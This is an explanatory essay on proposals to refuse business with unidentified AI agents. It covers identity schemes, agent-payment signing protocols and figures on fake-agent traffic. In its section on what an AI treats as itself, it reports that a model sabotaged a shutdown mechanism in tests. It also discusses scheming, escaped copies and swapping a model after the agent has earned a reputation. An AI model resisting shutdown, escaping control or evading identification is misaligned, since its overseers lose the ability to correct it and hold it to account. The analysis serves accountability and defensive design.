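# Refusing to Do Business with Unidentified AI Agents, and Whether It Hinders Scheming and Secret Collusion

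## What the proposal says and what counts as identifying an AI

One proposal for keeping AI systems accountable is for people, companies and other AI systems to refuse to do business with any AI agent that does not prove who it is. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone, such as buying, booking or contracting, with little supervision of each step. Its principal is the person or company that it acts for and that answers for it. An AI system needs computing power and electricity to run, and most ways of getting them involve a deal with somebody. If nobody will deal with a system, it should be harder for that system to grow or carry out plans of its own.

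David Brin, a science-fiction novelist with a doctorate in physics, proposed the idea in a 2023 WIRED essay, "Give Every AI a Soul—or Else". A year later he explained how it would work on the Mindplex podcast, where the hosts, Lisa Rein and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, raised several objections.

### Registration, refusal and rewards

Brin starts by complaining that the people who build AI expect one of three futures: a few dozen companies and governments stay in charge of their systems, AI spreads everywhere and multiplies without restraint, or a single system ends up ruling everything. He compares these to feudalism, chaos and absolute monarchy, and thinks none of them ever ended well. He argues that the societies that did better let people catch one another's mistakes, because people see a rival's delusions more easily than their own. Brin calls this reciprocal accountability and wants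 to extend it to AI, because humans cannot keep up with a machine that handles enormous amounts of data, but another machine probably can.

The plan needs separate AIs, each with something of its own to gain or lose. In *Claude answers GPT re ailien minds. And the winner is*, Brin (2026) told a reader of his blog that incentives for accountability only work if the entities have individuality. AIs above a certain level would therefore register, and each would keep an ID in a slot of memory on one particular computer at a known location. The rest of the system could run anywhere. When an AI asked to do business with a bank, an individual or a government, the other party would query ("ping") the ID and get back the AI's reputation.

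The proposal relies on refusal for enforcement. Brin expects that if a critical mass of people and institutions turned away AIs that present no ID, those AIs would do less business and end up with fewer resources than identified ones. The last part of the proposal is a system of rewards, modeled on the bounties that governments pay to whistleblowers. An AI that exposed another's misconduct would earn processor time, chips and other things it needs. Brin argues mainly by analogy with people that AIs would take up the offer. The bounties need registration because a reward has to go to a particular recipient, and registering is worth an AI's trouble only if refusal makes staying anonymous worse.

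Goertzel asked on Mindplex why the ID had to sit in a physical object when a cryptographic ID would do. He would rather trust mathematics than a machine that an army could seize. Brin conceded that the ID might be cryptographic, but he wanted the extra layer of verification and the ability to say of a system gone rogue, "I know where her chip is." A shop could use either design to turn away an agent that fails the check.

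Brin prefers refusal to detailed regulation because a general incentive can stay in place as the technology changes. Regulators, he says, focus on specific mechanics and cannot keep up. The proposal also needs only a critical mass of businesses to refuse, not all of them. Some could keep serving anonymous agents without wrecking the scheme, so long as they could not supply everything such an agent wants. Brin does not say how large the critical mass would have to be, though the scheme's success depends heavily on it. He would have governments get the campaign started.

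According to Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), a summary of an interview, he now calls for a stricter policy, with mandatory unique digital licences for every agent and "white hat" AI to fight bad actors. The version he described on the podcast covered only agents above a certain level. A mandate also needs the regulators he had called too slow.

Brin had doubts from the start. He called the ID scheme a "very tentative idea", which he reached by looking for the closest parallel to what already works among humans, and he agreed with Goertzel that it was not clear it would work among AIs. He also thought it had a time limit, because humans can bargain only while they control the electricity and the chips, which he guessed would be another twenty to thirty years. More recently, in a short statement for a study of resilience in the AI age, Brin (2026) described reciprocal competition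 as the only method that ever tamed human predators. Even if that is right, it applies to humans, who cannot copy themselves or merge. Goertzel had already argued that ten thousand AIs could fuse into one mind in a way that ten thousand people cannot, so most of them would have to want to stay separate.

The other objections on Mindplex concerned adoption. Rein worried that customers would end up inside corporate silos, each with its own trusted AI. Goertzel saw no technical obstacle, but he expected American businesses to reject Iranian, North Korean or Russian IDs, and he remarked that there is no unified "us" to refuse unidentified agents. He also doubted that the idea needed new rules. Banks and some other firms must already verify their customers' identities under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, and he thought these would apply to AI economic agents just as they do to human ones.

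### Four things "identify yourself" can mean

That conversation moved between several ideas of identity within a few minutes. Brin compared his ID to a driver's licence and wanted it to return the holder's reputation. Rein thought the purpose was to know on whose behalf an AI acts and to have a clear record of where it comes from. Goertzel's KYC rules are meant to identify the human or company behind an account. These differences seldom matter for people, because each body goes with one legal person and one history, so a single card can cover all of them. But a software agent can meet one of these requirements and fail the rest.

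The least demanding requirement is AI disclosure, where an agent says that it is an AI but not which AI it is or whose. The European Union's AI Act contains a duty of this kind. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that a person who knows they are dealing with an AI may still not know whether attackers can easily manipulate it, or whom to pursue if it causes harm.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of identity. Thin identity links an AI's action to a responsible human or company. Thick identity distinguishes one AI actor from another as a lasting unit that can itself be rewarded or punished. The paper argues that thick identity requires an identifier that stays attached to a stable, coherent set of goals. In its hypothetical example, a homeowner lets an AI assistant speed up the internet connection. The assistant makes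 seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and works alongside a cluster of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of these AIs had been connecting to a defence contractor's network. Investigators would need thin identity to find the person who started the offending agent, and thick identity to determine how many AI actors there were and which of them to penalise.

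Arbel and colleagues cite the legal scholar Jack Balkin for the opposing view, that the thick problem doesn't need solving. He holds that the key question for law is how to divide rights and duties among human beings when robots and AI entities cause injury. Arbel and colleagues reply with the case of a Walmart employee who goes on a killing spree. If the law could punish only Walmart, it would leave out the one party who knew about the plan and could easily have stopped it. This reply holds to the extent that an AI agent has goals of its own and changes course when threatened with a loss. Where the agent did what its user wanted, thin identity is already enough to find the right party to hold responsible.

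Provenance is verifiable information on where a system comes from: its developer, model, operator and certifications. The ID that Chan and colleagues propose combines a unique identifier with attributes such as the organisation that runs the system, its safety certifications and any earlier incidents. An earlier paper, *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), describes a similar set of information called an "agent card", and defines an agent identifier as indicating "whether and which" agents take part in an interaction. In Chan and colleagues' scheme, each ID belongs to an instance, roughly one user's chat session, so two sessions of the same assistant would have two IDs. Arbel and colleagues therefore class this scheme among those that could solve the thin problem but leave the thick one unsolved.

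Suppose a shopping agent tries to buy a $900 laptop from an online shop and asks for delivery to a parcel locker. If the agent provides only AI disclosure, the shop learns that it is dealing with an AI. The shop can then apply any policy it has for software buyers, but it has no one to contact if the payment fails.

With thin identity, the shop learns that the agent acts for Dana Reyes, whose identity a bank has verified, so it knows whom to bill or sue. The shop still cannot tell whether the same software ordered and returned thirty laptops for a different customer last month, or whether Reyes knows what the agent is doing in her name.

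Thick identity would fill the first of those gaps. The shop would know that the agent has made four hundred purchases across the web, two of them disputed, and that it could lose a deposit if it cheats. The shop might learn this without learning Reyes's name. But if somebody has since replaced the model or changed its standing instructions, that record predicts very little about the next purchase.

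The shop would learn from provenance which company's model the agent runs on, that it is the version released in March, and which shopping service operates the agent. If the shop has read that this version obeys instructions planted in web pages, it can ask for a human to confirm the order. But a million other agents may have the same provenance, so the shop can't use it to tell Reyes's agent from a thief's.

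Each of these facts is useful only if the shop can check it. An agent can type any name, so practical schemes rely on a credential, a digitally signed statement about an agent that another party can verify. An unidentified system is an AI system that presents no valid credential, even if it says it is an AI. Brin's ping is mainly a request for thick identity, since a reputation has to belong to a lasting individual. A shop that worries about unpaid bills may accept thin identity, so many businesses could refuse unidentified agents without achieving Brin's purpose.

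### Who would be hiding

Brin's strongest claim, made at the end of the Mindplex conversation, was that refusing to do business with unidentified AIs would put "scheming" AIs at a disadvantage even if they were "cryptically" cooperating deep under the surface. Scheming means that an AI pursues aims its overseers would reject and hides this from them. Secret collusion is coordination that AI systems hide from their overseers. Either can occur without the other. Two pricing agents might secretly coordinate to keep prices high because their owners told them to maximise profit, and a single AI can scheme alone.

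The claim holds for an AI that withholds its ID, if enough others refuse to deal with it, but not necessarily for an AI that shows one. Two registered agents that secretly cooperate would both pass the check and be served, and Brin would have to rely on rivals to notice and report them. How much refusal hinders an AI therefore depends on who is hiding, and four cases need to be considered separately.

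An escaped copy is an AI system running on computers outside its developer's control. It has no principal, so it cannot truthfully show thin identity. To do business, it must steal or forge a credential, persuade a human to front for it, or find counterparties (whoever is on the other side of a transaction with an agent) who do not ask for identification. Refusal should therefore hinder escaped copies the most.

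A criminal's agent may be obedient and have a clean provenance, because a fraudster can rent the same commercial model as anyone else. In this case the human is hiding, so thin identity threatens them directly, while AI disclosure does them little harm.

An operator may also use many false identities to pose as many independent actors, which is called a Sybil attack. A single seller who writes a thousand customer reviews is doing this. People can do it without AI, but Arbel and colleagues note that starting another instance of a model is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity or setting up a company. Brin raised a version of the problem when he said that nobody can give the vote to something that makes infinite copies of itself. Goertzel answered that tying each AI to a separate physical body would not solve it, since a rich enough AI could build a factory to make more bodies,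 and so more voters. Requiring ID would not deter such an operator, because it has many identities to show.

The hardest case is a deployed system that schemes while holding valid credentials. A reputable company built it, and a real customer answers for it but may be honest and unaware of the scheming. Refusing to deal with unidentified agents does not hinder this system until somebody catches it.

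### The chain

Brin's idea depends on five steps to hinder any of these actors: issuing, checking, detecting, refusing and revoking. A failure at any step weakens the whole scheme. If issuers hand out credentials without verifying who is behind an agent, the Sybil operator can collect as many as it likes. If checking is poor, an attacker can forge an ID in a trusted issuer's name or attach a genuine ID to a different system, two of the threats that Chan and colleagues list.

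Detection matters because a shop that also serves humans cannot demand an agent's credential from a customer it takes for a person. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) says that counterparties that expect to deal only with agents could require IDs before an interaction, while those that also deal with others may have more difficulty. The proposal also requires businesses to refuse the unidentified agents they detect, and even people who favour IDs disagree about this. Chan and colleagues suggest slowing down requests from systems without IDs in settings such as financial transactions, but say these systems should still have access to services. Arbel and colleagues think voluntary adoption is insufficient and turn to legal mandates.

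Revocation means cancelling a credential so that counterparties stop accepting it. It is the only step that affects a system that was properly identified all along, and it works only if somebody notices the misconduct and counterparties learn of the cancellation. A shop that hasn't learned of it will keep serving the agent, and will probably trust it more than an anonymous one.

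## How an identity is tied to an AI system

An agent's identity could be tied to at least five things: the model weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds), the running instance, the account it uses, the machine it runs on, and its principal. An AI system can change one of these and keep the rest, as happens whenever it copies itself, starts a helper or gets an update.

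The home-internet assistant that Arbel and colleagues imagine does most of this within twenty minutes. The assistant and its seventeen copies make eighteen running instances, alongside a model from a second company. The first company could also move the assistant to a newer model halfway through the job.

| What carries the identity | Seventeen copies start | Another company's model helps | A newer model takes over |
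|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | All eighteen match, and so do other customers' assistants | The helper has different weights and looks like a stranger | The identity ends, although the customer, task and memory stay the same |
| Running instance | Each copy is an individual, which may last only minutes | One more individual appears, with no built-in link to the rest | It is unclear whether the old instance survived |
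| Account | One account covers all eighteen | The helper runs under an account somewhere else | The account keeps a reputation that the old model earned |
| Machine | The copies may share chips with strangers or spread over several data centres | The helper runs on somebody else's machines | Nothing changes |
| Principal | The homeowner answers for all eighteen without knowing they exist | The helper may answer to the homeowner, to the first company or to someone else | Nothing changes |

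None of the five lasts through all these events and still tells the copies apart. In the story, the log lists "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" as the approver of one of the suspicious routes. Nobody recognises that build, and anyone could have typed its name. The tools that websites already use don't solve this either. As *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out, an agent's access token for one service cannot link the agent to what it did on another, or link a helper to the agent that started it. IP addresses change, and several users may share one.

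Practical designs therefore tie several of these carriers together with digital signatures. Whoever holds a private key can sign a message with it, and anyone with the matching public key can then check that the private key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the message since. The designs differ in who issues the credentials, what gets signed and who can trace a signature back to a person.

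### An ID from the company that runs the agent

In the early scheme of Chan and colleagues, the natural issuer of an ID is the deployer, the company that runs an AI system for its users. When a session starts, the deployer creates and signs an ID for it. The agent presents this ID to the shop, which checks the signature. An encrypted web connection stops an attacker from changing the ID on the way, and the signature stops an attacker from inventing one in the deployer's name. It is harder to stop somebody from attaching a genuine ID to a different system. That requires binding the ID to what the agent actually sends, and Chan and colleagues suggest borrowing from C2PA, a standard for verifiable claims about where content comes from.

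An investigator who wants the user's name would go to the deployer. Chan and colleagues think it may be right to show this name only to government authorities. An ID can also record how instances are related, so the ID of each of the seventeen copies could list the original assistant as its ancestor. The helper from the second company would carry an ID from a different deployer, and an investigator could link the two only if somebody recorded the call.

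The scheme is less useful when nobody acts as deployer. A person running an open model at home, or an escaped copy of a model, can sign any ID, but a shop has no particular reason to trust the signature.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents*, also led by Chan, distinguishes identity binding from certification. Identity binding means authenticating a person or company and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. Besides the user, the link could cover the user's employer, a manager who reviews the agent's work, or an insurer that has agreed to pay for some of its mistakes. Certification covers claims about the agent itself, such as which tools it can use, how much it may do without human approval, and whether it deletes sensitive data after use. An auditor could sign such claims without naming the user.

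A certificate is only as reliable as the checks behind it. The paper cites TRUSTe, later TrustArc, a company that certified websites' privacy policies and often did none of the checks it claimed to do. In 2009 the economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without one. This is an example of adverse selection, since lax certification mostly attracts applicants who need it. Certifiers of agents could have the same problem, and their claims about an agent's behaviour can also go out of date while the agent is still running.

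### A corporation run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues would attach the identity to a new kind of legal person, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans own and AIs run. It can hold property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. As with an ordinary company, the owners normally risk only what they invested. But courts could take their other assets if they used the A-corp to hide a fraud or left it without enough money.

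Setting up an A-corp starts with a public registry, which records that the A-corp exists, who owns it and which public keys belong to it. The owner gives the master private key to an AI manager, and whoever holds this key can spend the A-corp's money and commit it to contracts. The manager can also issue tokens that grant narrower powers. When an AI tries to pay for something, the bank checks its signature against the registry and confirms that the purchase is within the token's limits. Arbel and colleagues expect these checks to take about a tenth to a third of a second.

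In the home-internet example, the assistant might let copy 1 inspect the network settings without changing them and let copy 12 spend up to $100. The second company's model would get permission to read the settings and give advice. The bank would not have to decide whether copy 1 and copy 12 are the same agent. If money goes missing, an investigator can trace the token to the master key and then to the owner. A newer model can take over the key, but the A-corp keeps its debts. The A-corp also can't excuse itself by saying that a helper exceeded its instructions, because the law would not recognise the helper as a separate party.

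This works for actions that require a signature. A neighbour's router that accepts a default password doesn't require a signature, so the intrusion that brought the FBI to the door could still have happened without leaving a token in the record.

The A-corp as described so far supplies thin identity, since it leads to a human owner. Arbel and colleagues go further and claim that it would also produce thick identity, without any person having to work out which AIs share which goals. The managing AI, which holds the master key, would have its own reason to find out, because a helper with other goals could spend the A-corp's money on them and the manager could not get it back. They imagine one assistant told to book a flight to Istanbul and another told to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul assistant holds the key, it might let the other one research car services to the airport, and give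 it more permissions as trust grows. An A-corp whose manager trusts the wrong AI runs out of money and can no longer pay for computing power, so the A-corps that last would tend to be those that behave as if they had a single set of goals.

This prediction is modelled on how human firms behave, and nobody has yet run an A-corp to test it. It depends on managers being able to judge the goals of other AIs, and Arbel and colleagues concede that AIs may not know their own goals. The goals could also be coherent but bad, because a scheming manager and copies that share its aims would still form a well-defined thick individual.

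Evidence on what an AI treats as itself is limited. Arbel and colleagues cite tests in which Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model resisted less when its instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when they read that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend their self-interest to copies. If that's right, cancelling the ID of one copy would do little to deter the others. But the inference rests on small changes of wording, and the effect of "the machine" appeared only in o3.

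### What a secure chip can prove

Brin wanted part of each AI's identity to sit in one particular computer. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes something similar. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft has no authority as a standard and expires on 16 October 2026 unless an update replaces it. Drake is affiliated with 1id.com, which the draft gives as an example of a service that enrols agents, so the claims for the scheme do not come from a neutral party.

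The strongest version uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip built into many computers. The manufacturer puts a unique private key into each chip and signs a certificate for it. The chip is designed so that the key can't be copied out. To enrol, the agent proves to a registrar that it can use this key, and the registrar checks the manufacturer's certificate. A registry operator then checks that the chip doesn't already back another identity, and assigns a permanent number. The registrar then issues standard login tokens, which many websites can already check.

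The rule of one identity per device is meant to deter Sybil attacks, since a thousand identities would require a thousand devices. Drake thinks this makes large-scale fraud uneconomic, but that depends on how much the fraud brings in. The scheme also accepts USB security keys. If they cost $30 each, a thousand would cost $30,000, which is a lot to spend on fake product reviews but not on a serious attack on bank accounts. Each registry enforces the rule only within its own part of the system, so someone could use the same device in several registries that don't compare records. Many agents also run in the cloud, where the "chip" may be software. The company that controls the underlying machine can create as many virtual chips as it likes, so Drake gives them a lower trust rating than physical ones. Agents with no hardware protection can still enrol, at the lowest rating.

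The scheme has a more serious gap as a basis for refusing business, because Drake designed it for autonomous entities, with human operators "accommodated but not required". On that principle, an escaped copy that controlled a computer with a TPM could enrol and receive the highest trust rating. It would have a lasting identity that could gain or lose a reputation, which is close to what Brin wanted, but a shop would have no principal to bill or sue.

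A valid signature from such a chip shows that a key inside that particular device produced it, and that nobody has moved the key to another device. It doesn't show which system sent the message. Brin allowed everything except the hardware kernel to run anywhere, so all eighteen assistants could send their messages to the same chip for signing, and so could a completely different model. Knowing where the chip is would let the authorities seize it and revoke the system's ID, but they might not catch the system itself, which would keep running elsewhere without an ID. How much that hurt the system would depend on who still dealt with it.

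*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes how an operator could register an agent properly, let it earn a good reputation, and then secretly replace the model with a malicious one. The signatures would remain valid throughout. The paper notes that SPIFFE, a standard for identifying cloud software, shows which machine or software container is running, but not which weights it is running or whether the agent still behaves as it used to.

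One proposed way to tie an identity to a model is to include a hash of the model, a short code computed from its files that changes if the files change, and to keep comparing the agent's behaviour with its declared profile. The hash alone isn't enough, because an operator could publish the correct hash and run a different model. Comparing behaviour can reveal the swap if the new model behaves differently in ways that someone is measuring. A substitute that behaved normally until a sufficiently valuable purchase came along would go undetected until then.

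Some processors can also run a program in a sealed area and sign a measurement of what they loaded, which could in principle include the model's weights. Ramil and colleagues leave this hardware out so that their scheme works on a wide range of machines. Even perfect proof of which weights were running would not be enough for a shop to predict an agent's behavior, because the same weights can behave very differently with different instructions and memories. And as Arbel and colleagues point out, anyone with access can examine a model's billions of weights, but nobody has much idea what they mean, so a scheming model on genuine hardware would pass the same check as an honest one.

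### Hiding the principal from the shop

An identity that helps hold an agent accountable also makes surveillance easier. If an agent shows the same permanent number to every service, two shops that compare records can tell they have the same customer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that leaked logs could show attackers which agents are worth hijacking and which websites they visit. Some people also need anonymity for their safety, or to report wrongdoing at work. The paper suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the identities and reveal one when there is good reason, much as an internet provider can identify a subscriber for a criminal investigation.

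Arbel and colleagues want something similar. They compare an A-corp's credential to a credit card, where the merchant learns that the card is valid and the bank knows whose it is. But a bank keeps its list of cardholders secret, and they want the ownership of A-corps to be public, so a merchant could look up the owner in the registry. They do not explain how to keep the owner's identity from merchants while making ownership public.

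A registry can hide more by using pairwise pseudonyms. It gives each service a different code for the same person, and that code stays the same each time the person returns. A shop can then recognise a returning customer, but two shops that compare codes find no match. The registry can still link every code to a person, so one dishonest employee or one stolen database could expose everybody.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe a Chinese national system that divides this knowledge between two government agencies, a method they call split-knowledge binding. Registration is voluntary under present law. The researchers work for organisations involved in the system and wrote before its public launch, scheduled for the third quarter of 2026, so they report its design but no results from use.

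An owner starts in an app from the State Information Center, a public institution under China's economic planning agency. The app sends her to an identity service run by the Ministry of Public Security, which checks who she is, partly by scanning her face, and gives the Center a pairwise pseudonym, an identifier for her that is used only with the Center. The Center never receives her name. For a company, a separate agency that manages business registrations takes the ministry's place. The Center then registers the agent's public key and signs a credential stating that the agent belongs to a verified owner. When the agent calls a service that requires accountability, it produces fresh proof that it holds the credential. This proof shows that a real person or company owns the agent, and the service keeps it in case of trouble.

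Tracing an agent to a person reverses this process. A legal authority orders the Center to disclose the pseudonym behind the agent, then orders the ministry to disclose whose pseudonym it is. Neither agency can make the full link alone, and the services hold neither agency's records. A thief would therefore have to copy both agencies' databases to identify the person behind an agent.

If the home assistant were registered this way, helpers that shared its connection to the system would also share its key. A trace would lead to the homeowner but could not show which of the eighteen copies had acted. He and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and some remaining privacy leaks. The Center can see that several agents have the same owner and can build a profile of her, though without her name. Each agent also has the same public address everywhere, so services can still share information about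 it.

The main weakness is that both agencies belong to one state. A government that can compel both can unmask anyone, and no technical control blocks an improper order. Each agency may keep a log of its own step, but no oversight body can currently combine the logs to see who was unmasked, and the system does not notify the person concerned. A stronger alternative would use cryptography to split the power to unmask, so that a set number of separate parties had to cooperate to recover a name. He and colleagues concede that this would resist abuse better, but object that managing the keys on a national scale would be difficult and that the state would probably appoint the parties anyway. They also say a design like theirs should not be used where courts cannot be shown to restrain the authorities, but they do not judge whether China's courts can be shown to do so.

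Because the owner's identity is hidden from the shop, a shop cheated by one of these agents has to persuade the authorities to start a trace. The trace may lead to the wrong person, since a fraudster can pay or pressure somebody else to register the agent. Every signature is then genuine, but it identifies a front man who may have no money. He and his colleagues expect a black market in such registrations, because every earlier real-name system has produced one. Their design makes the trade somewhat easier, since the ministry checks a person's identity once and the person can then register more agents without another check.

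## How a seller checks an agent's identity

An online shop deals with an agent through web requests, so an agent's identity is useful only if the shop can connect it to those requests. Websites have traditionally relied on the user-agent string, a line of text that a program sends to identify itself, and on the IP address that a request comes from. Anyone can copy a user-agent string. An IP address is harder to fake, but an agent's operator often rents it from a cloud company, which makes it difficult to tell whose traffic it carries.

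In the newer approach, the agent signs its requests. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes one such scheme, Web Bot Auth, which Visa and Mastercard have both built on. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which protects websites and filters their traffic, and Major works at Google. Suppose Dana Reyes's agent uses Web Bot Auth when it tries to buy the $900 laptop.

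### One purchase from start to finish

The shopping service that runs Reyes's agent first creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures. It publishes the public key, which can only check signatures, on its website.

When the agent asks the shop for the laptop's page, it adds three lines to the request. They contain the signature, a description of what the signature covers and when it expires, and the web address where the shop can find the public key. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours.

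The shop fetches the public key and keeps a copy for later visits. It has to record which address each key came from. Otherwise an attacker could get the shop to store a key from his own website, then sign requests that give the shopping service's address. The shop would find a stored key that matches the signature and blame the service for whatever the attacker did. The service would have no way to notice, because the shop would never contact the service's website.

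Next, the shop works out what text the agent should have signed, tests the signature against it, and confirms that the signature hasn't expired. It must also check whether somebody has copied and resent an earlier request. Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, explain how Cloudflare checks for this with agents registered with Visa or Mastercard. Each request must include a nonce, a code the agent uses only once, and Cloudflare rejects any request whose nonce it has recently seen.

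Basic Web Bot Auth doesn't require a nonce, and its signature may cover as little as the shop's domain name. Anyone who obtained such a signature could attach it to a different order at the same shop until it expired. An agent can prevent this by also signing the page address and the contents of the order. Meunier and Major leave that optional, partly because most automated traffic only reads pages and has no contents to sign.

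Web Bot Auth has no way to tell shops that a key has been cancelled. If the shopping service discovers that a thief has its private key, it can only take the matching public key off its website and wait for shops to refresh their copies. In one of the draft's examples, a copy stays valid for a day. If a shop refreshed its copy at 9 a.m. and the service removed the key at 10, the thief could keep buying from that shop until 9 the next morning.

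The shop now knows that the request came from somebody with the service's private key, but not whether Reyes asked for a laptop. To check that, it needs a record of what she authorised, such as one laptop for up to $1,000, delivered to a particular locker. Web Bot Auth doesn't provide this record, so it has to come from a payment protocol. The shop accepts the order if it matches the record.

The check can also fail when no one has cheated, for example because the service's website is down and the shop can't get the key. Meunier and Major call such a request "unverified" and keep it separate from one whose signature is wrong. They advise shops to treat the unverified status as one signal among several. During an outage, a shop that refused every unverified request would turn away all of that service's agents, including those acting for honest customers.

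### Which systems cover which steps

Web Bot Auth uses a signing method, HTTP Message Signatures, that is already a published standard. Web Bot Auth itself has been a working-group draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) since 1 September 2026, and the draft expires on 5 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

A valid Web Bot Auth signature shows that whoever signed the request holds a key published at a certain address, but not who runs the agent or whether the agent is honest. Anyone who controls a domain name can publish a key there. An escaped copy with a domain could pass the check, and a Sybil operator could use a thousand domains to look like a thousand unrelated services. Meunier and Major designed the scheme for honest agents that want websites to recognise them, so they don't try to stop an agent from abandoning one address and starting again at another. For privacy,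 they also recommend that a key represent a company or a role instead of an individual.

A shop could therefore refuse every unsigned request and still do little to carry out Brin's proposal. It would also have to be selective about whose signatures it accepts.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, makes that selection for the shop. According to VentureBeat, Visa vets each agent before giving it a signing key. Visa also hosts the directory where shops look up the public keys. A signed request indicates whether the agent is browsing or paying, and it can carry information about the customer and the payment. The signature proves only that the agent is on Visa's list, although Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* states that checking it ensures that a request comes from a trustworthy source. Whether the agent deserves trust depends on how well Visa vetted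 it, the same problem TRUSTe had with websites.

Visa handles the customer's authorisation separately. In live purchases in Europe, Visa (2026) used Payment Passkeys to authenticate the cardholder and link each payment to the cardholder's explicit instruction. Together with the agent's signature, this comes close to thin identity, since the bank that issued the card knows who the cardholder is. The shop doesn't need to know this as long as it can rely on the bank.

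These purchases were real, but the programme was still small. In July 2026 Visa listed more than thirty card issuers but only four participating merchants: lastminute.com, Frasers, Cleverbridge and BrickDepot. It did not say how many purchases had been made. Mathieu Altwegg, Visa's head of product in Europe, told reporters that the company was "moving from concept to reality", according to Payment Expert (2026). The chief executive of lastminute.com called his company's part a pilot and said it was early days.

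Mastercard's Agent Pay works in much the same way. Cloudflare (2025) announced that Mastercard was building Web Bot Auth into it, and Mastercard's *Preparing for Agentic Commerce* gives merchants a checklist for testing whether they authenticate agents correctly. But Lohe and Allen say that Visa and Mastercard would start with separate directories of registered agents. A shop that checked only Visa's directory would not recognise an agent registered with Mastercard. Rein's worry about corporate silos applies here, though a shop can avoid the problem by checking both directories.

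Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) mainly covers authorisation. It extends two existing protocols, one for communication between agents and one for connecting agents to tools and data. Its central document is a "mandate", a signed record of what the buyer has approved. With a mandate from Reyes, the shop could check that the laptop was within her limits and produce the record if she later disputed the charge. The shop couldn't learn from the mandate which model placed the order, or whether that model had other aims. AP2's roadmap begins with version 0.1 and adds capabilities in later phases.

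Authorisation becomes harder to check when agents hire other agents. Suppose Reyes's agent asks a second agent to find the cheapest laptop, and the second agent gets a third to pay. Each should receive no more authority than the agent that hired it. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviewed the available standards and found none in use that lets a shop verify the whole chain. OAuth, the system behind many "log in with" buttons, handles one step of delegation well but not several. If the third agent overspends, the shop may have that agent's valid signature but no proof that its authority came from Reyes.

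"Know Your Agent" covers various products and practices modelled on banks' "know your customer" (KYC) checks, so the name doesn't guarantee any particular check. The identity company Vouched sells a platform under this name that applies KYC-style verification to software. HUMAN Security sells a related product that helps a shop tell authorised agents from malicious bots, based on where they come from and who sent them. Otsuka and colleagues found that products of this sort use incompatible credentials and rely on different authorities. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) uses the term more broadly, listing it with human escalation and liability allocation as ways to keep somebody accountable. A shop needs to find out whether the issuer of a "Know Your Agent" credential verified a human owner or only the software before accepting it.

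### How many sites check

The most widely repeated figure, from DataDome's *The AI Agent Identity Crisis*, is that about 80 percent of websites let fake AI agents in. DataDome sells protection against bots, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

The company sent 698,214 websites requests whose user-agent string falsely identified the sender as ChatGPT-User, one of OpenAI's agents. Of these sites, 79.7 percent let the request through without a challenge, and 17.8 percent stopped it. OpenAI publishes the IP addresses that ChatGPT-User uses, so every site could have detected the fake by checking the request's address against them.

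DataDome concludes that nearly 80 percent of websites can't tell a legitimate agent from an impostor, but its test doesn't show this. A site that lets anybody read its pages would have let the request through under any name. To learn whether the ChatGPT name made a difference, DataDome would have needed to compare the results with those of the same request sent under an unknown name, and it doesn't describe doing so.

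DataDome's earlier tests provide a rough substitute. DIGIT reported that in 2025 websites detected DataDome's fake Chrome browsers and bots based on curl, a tool for fetching web pages, only 21 percent of the time. They missed the other 79 percent, which is almost exactly the share of websites that later admitted a bot falsely claiming to be ChatGPT. The two rounds may have covered different sites and counted success differently, so the match could be a coincidence. Still, the most likely explanation is that most websites don't stop simple bots at all, and that the ChatGPT name fooled few of them.

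DataDome also did not try to buy anything, and a shop that lets anyone look at its laptops may be much stricter at the checkout. The study is good evidence that websites rarely check who is reading their pages, but it provides little evidence of how many shops would sell to an agent with a false identity.

DataDome also reports that 80 percent of AI agents don't identify themselves in a way that is hard to fake, such as through Web Bot Auth or a published list of IP addresses. It doesn't say how many agents it examined, or whether it gave more weight to the busiest ones. Some agents lack such identification for innocent reasons. For instance, an agent that runs on its user's own computer has the user's IP address, which wouldn't be on a published list. If the figure is even roughly right, a shop that refused every agent without a verifiable identity would currently refuse most of the honest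 ones, which makes the rule much more expensive.

Attackers impersonate known agents. DataDome counted 16.4 million requests from senders posing as Meta's web crawler and 7.9 million from senders posing as ChatGPT-User, according to a summary of its report by TechIntelPro (2026). Together, these equal about 0.3 percent of the 7.9 billion AI agent requests that DataDome's network recorded in January and February 2026. The true share could be higher, because DataDome can count only the fakes it recognises.

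A false name is most useful on sites that give known agents special treatment. DataDome warns that a site which admits agents by user-agent string alone also admits anyone who copies the string. It has also described a surge of visitors who seemed to come from ChatGPT but were scrapers, programs that copy a site's contents. One opened 109 product pages in five seconds. Signatures would help with this kind of fraud because a scraper can't sign as OpenAI without OpenAI's private key.

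### What a valid signature can hide

A thief who has the agent's private key passes every check in the signed purchase until shops stop accepting the key. He may also get past a shop's other bot defences, because Lohe and Allen announced a setting that would let website owners exempt all agents registered with Visa or Mastercard from them. The setting would help shops that block most bots but don't want to lose sales, but it would also make a registered agent's key more valuable to steal.

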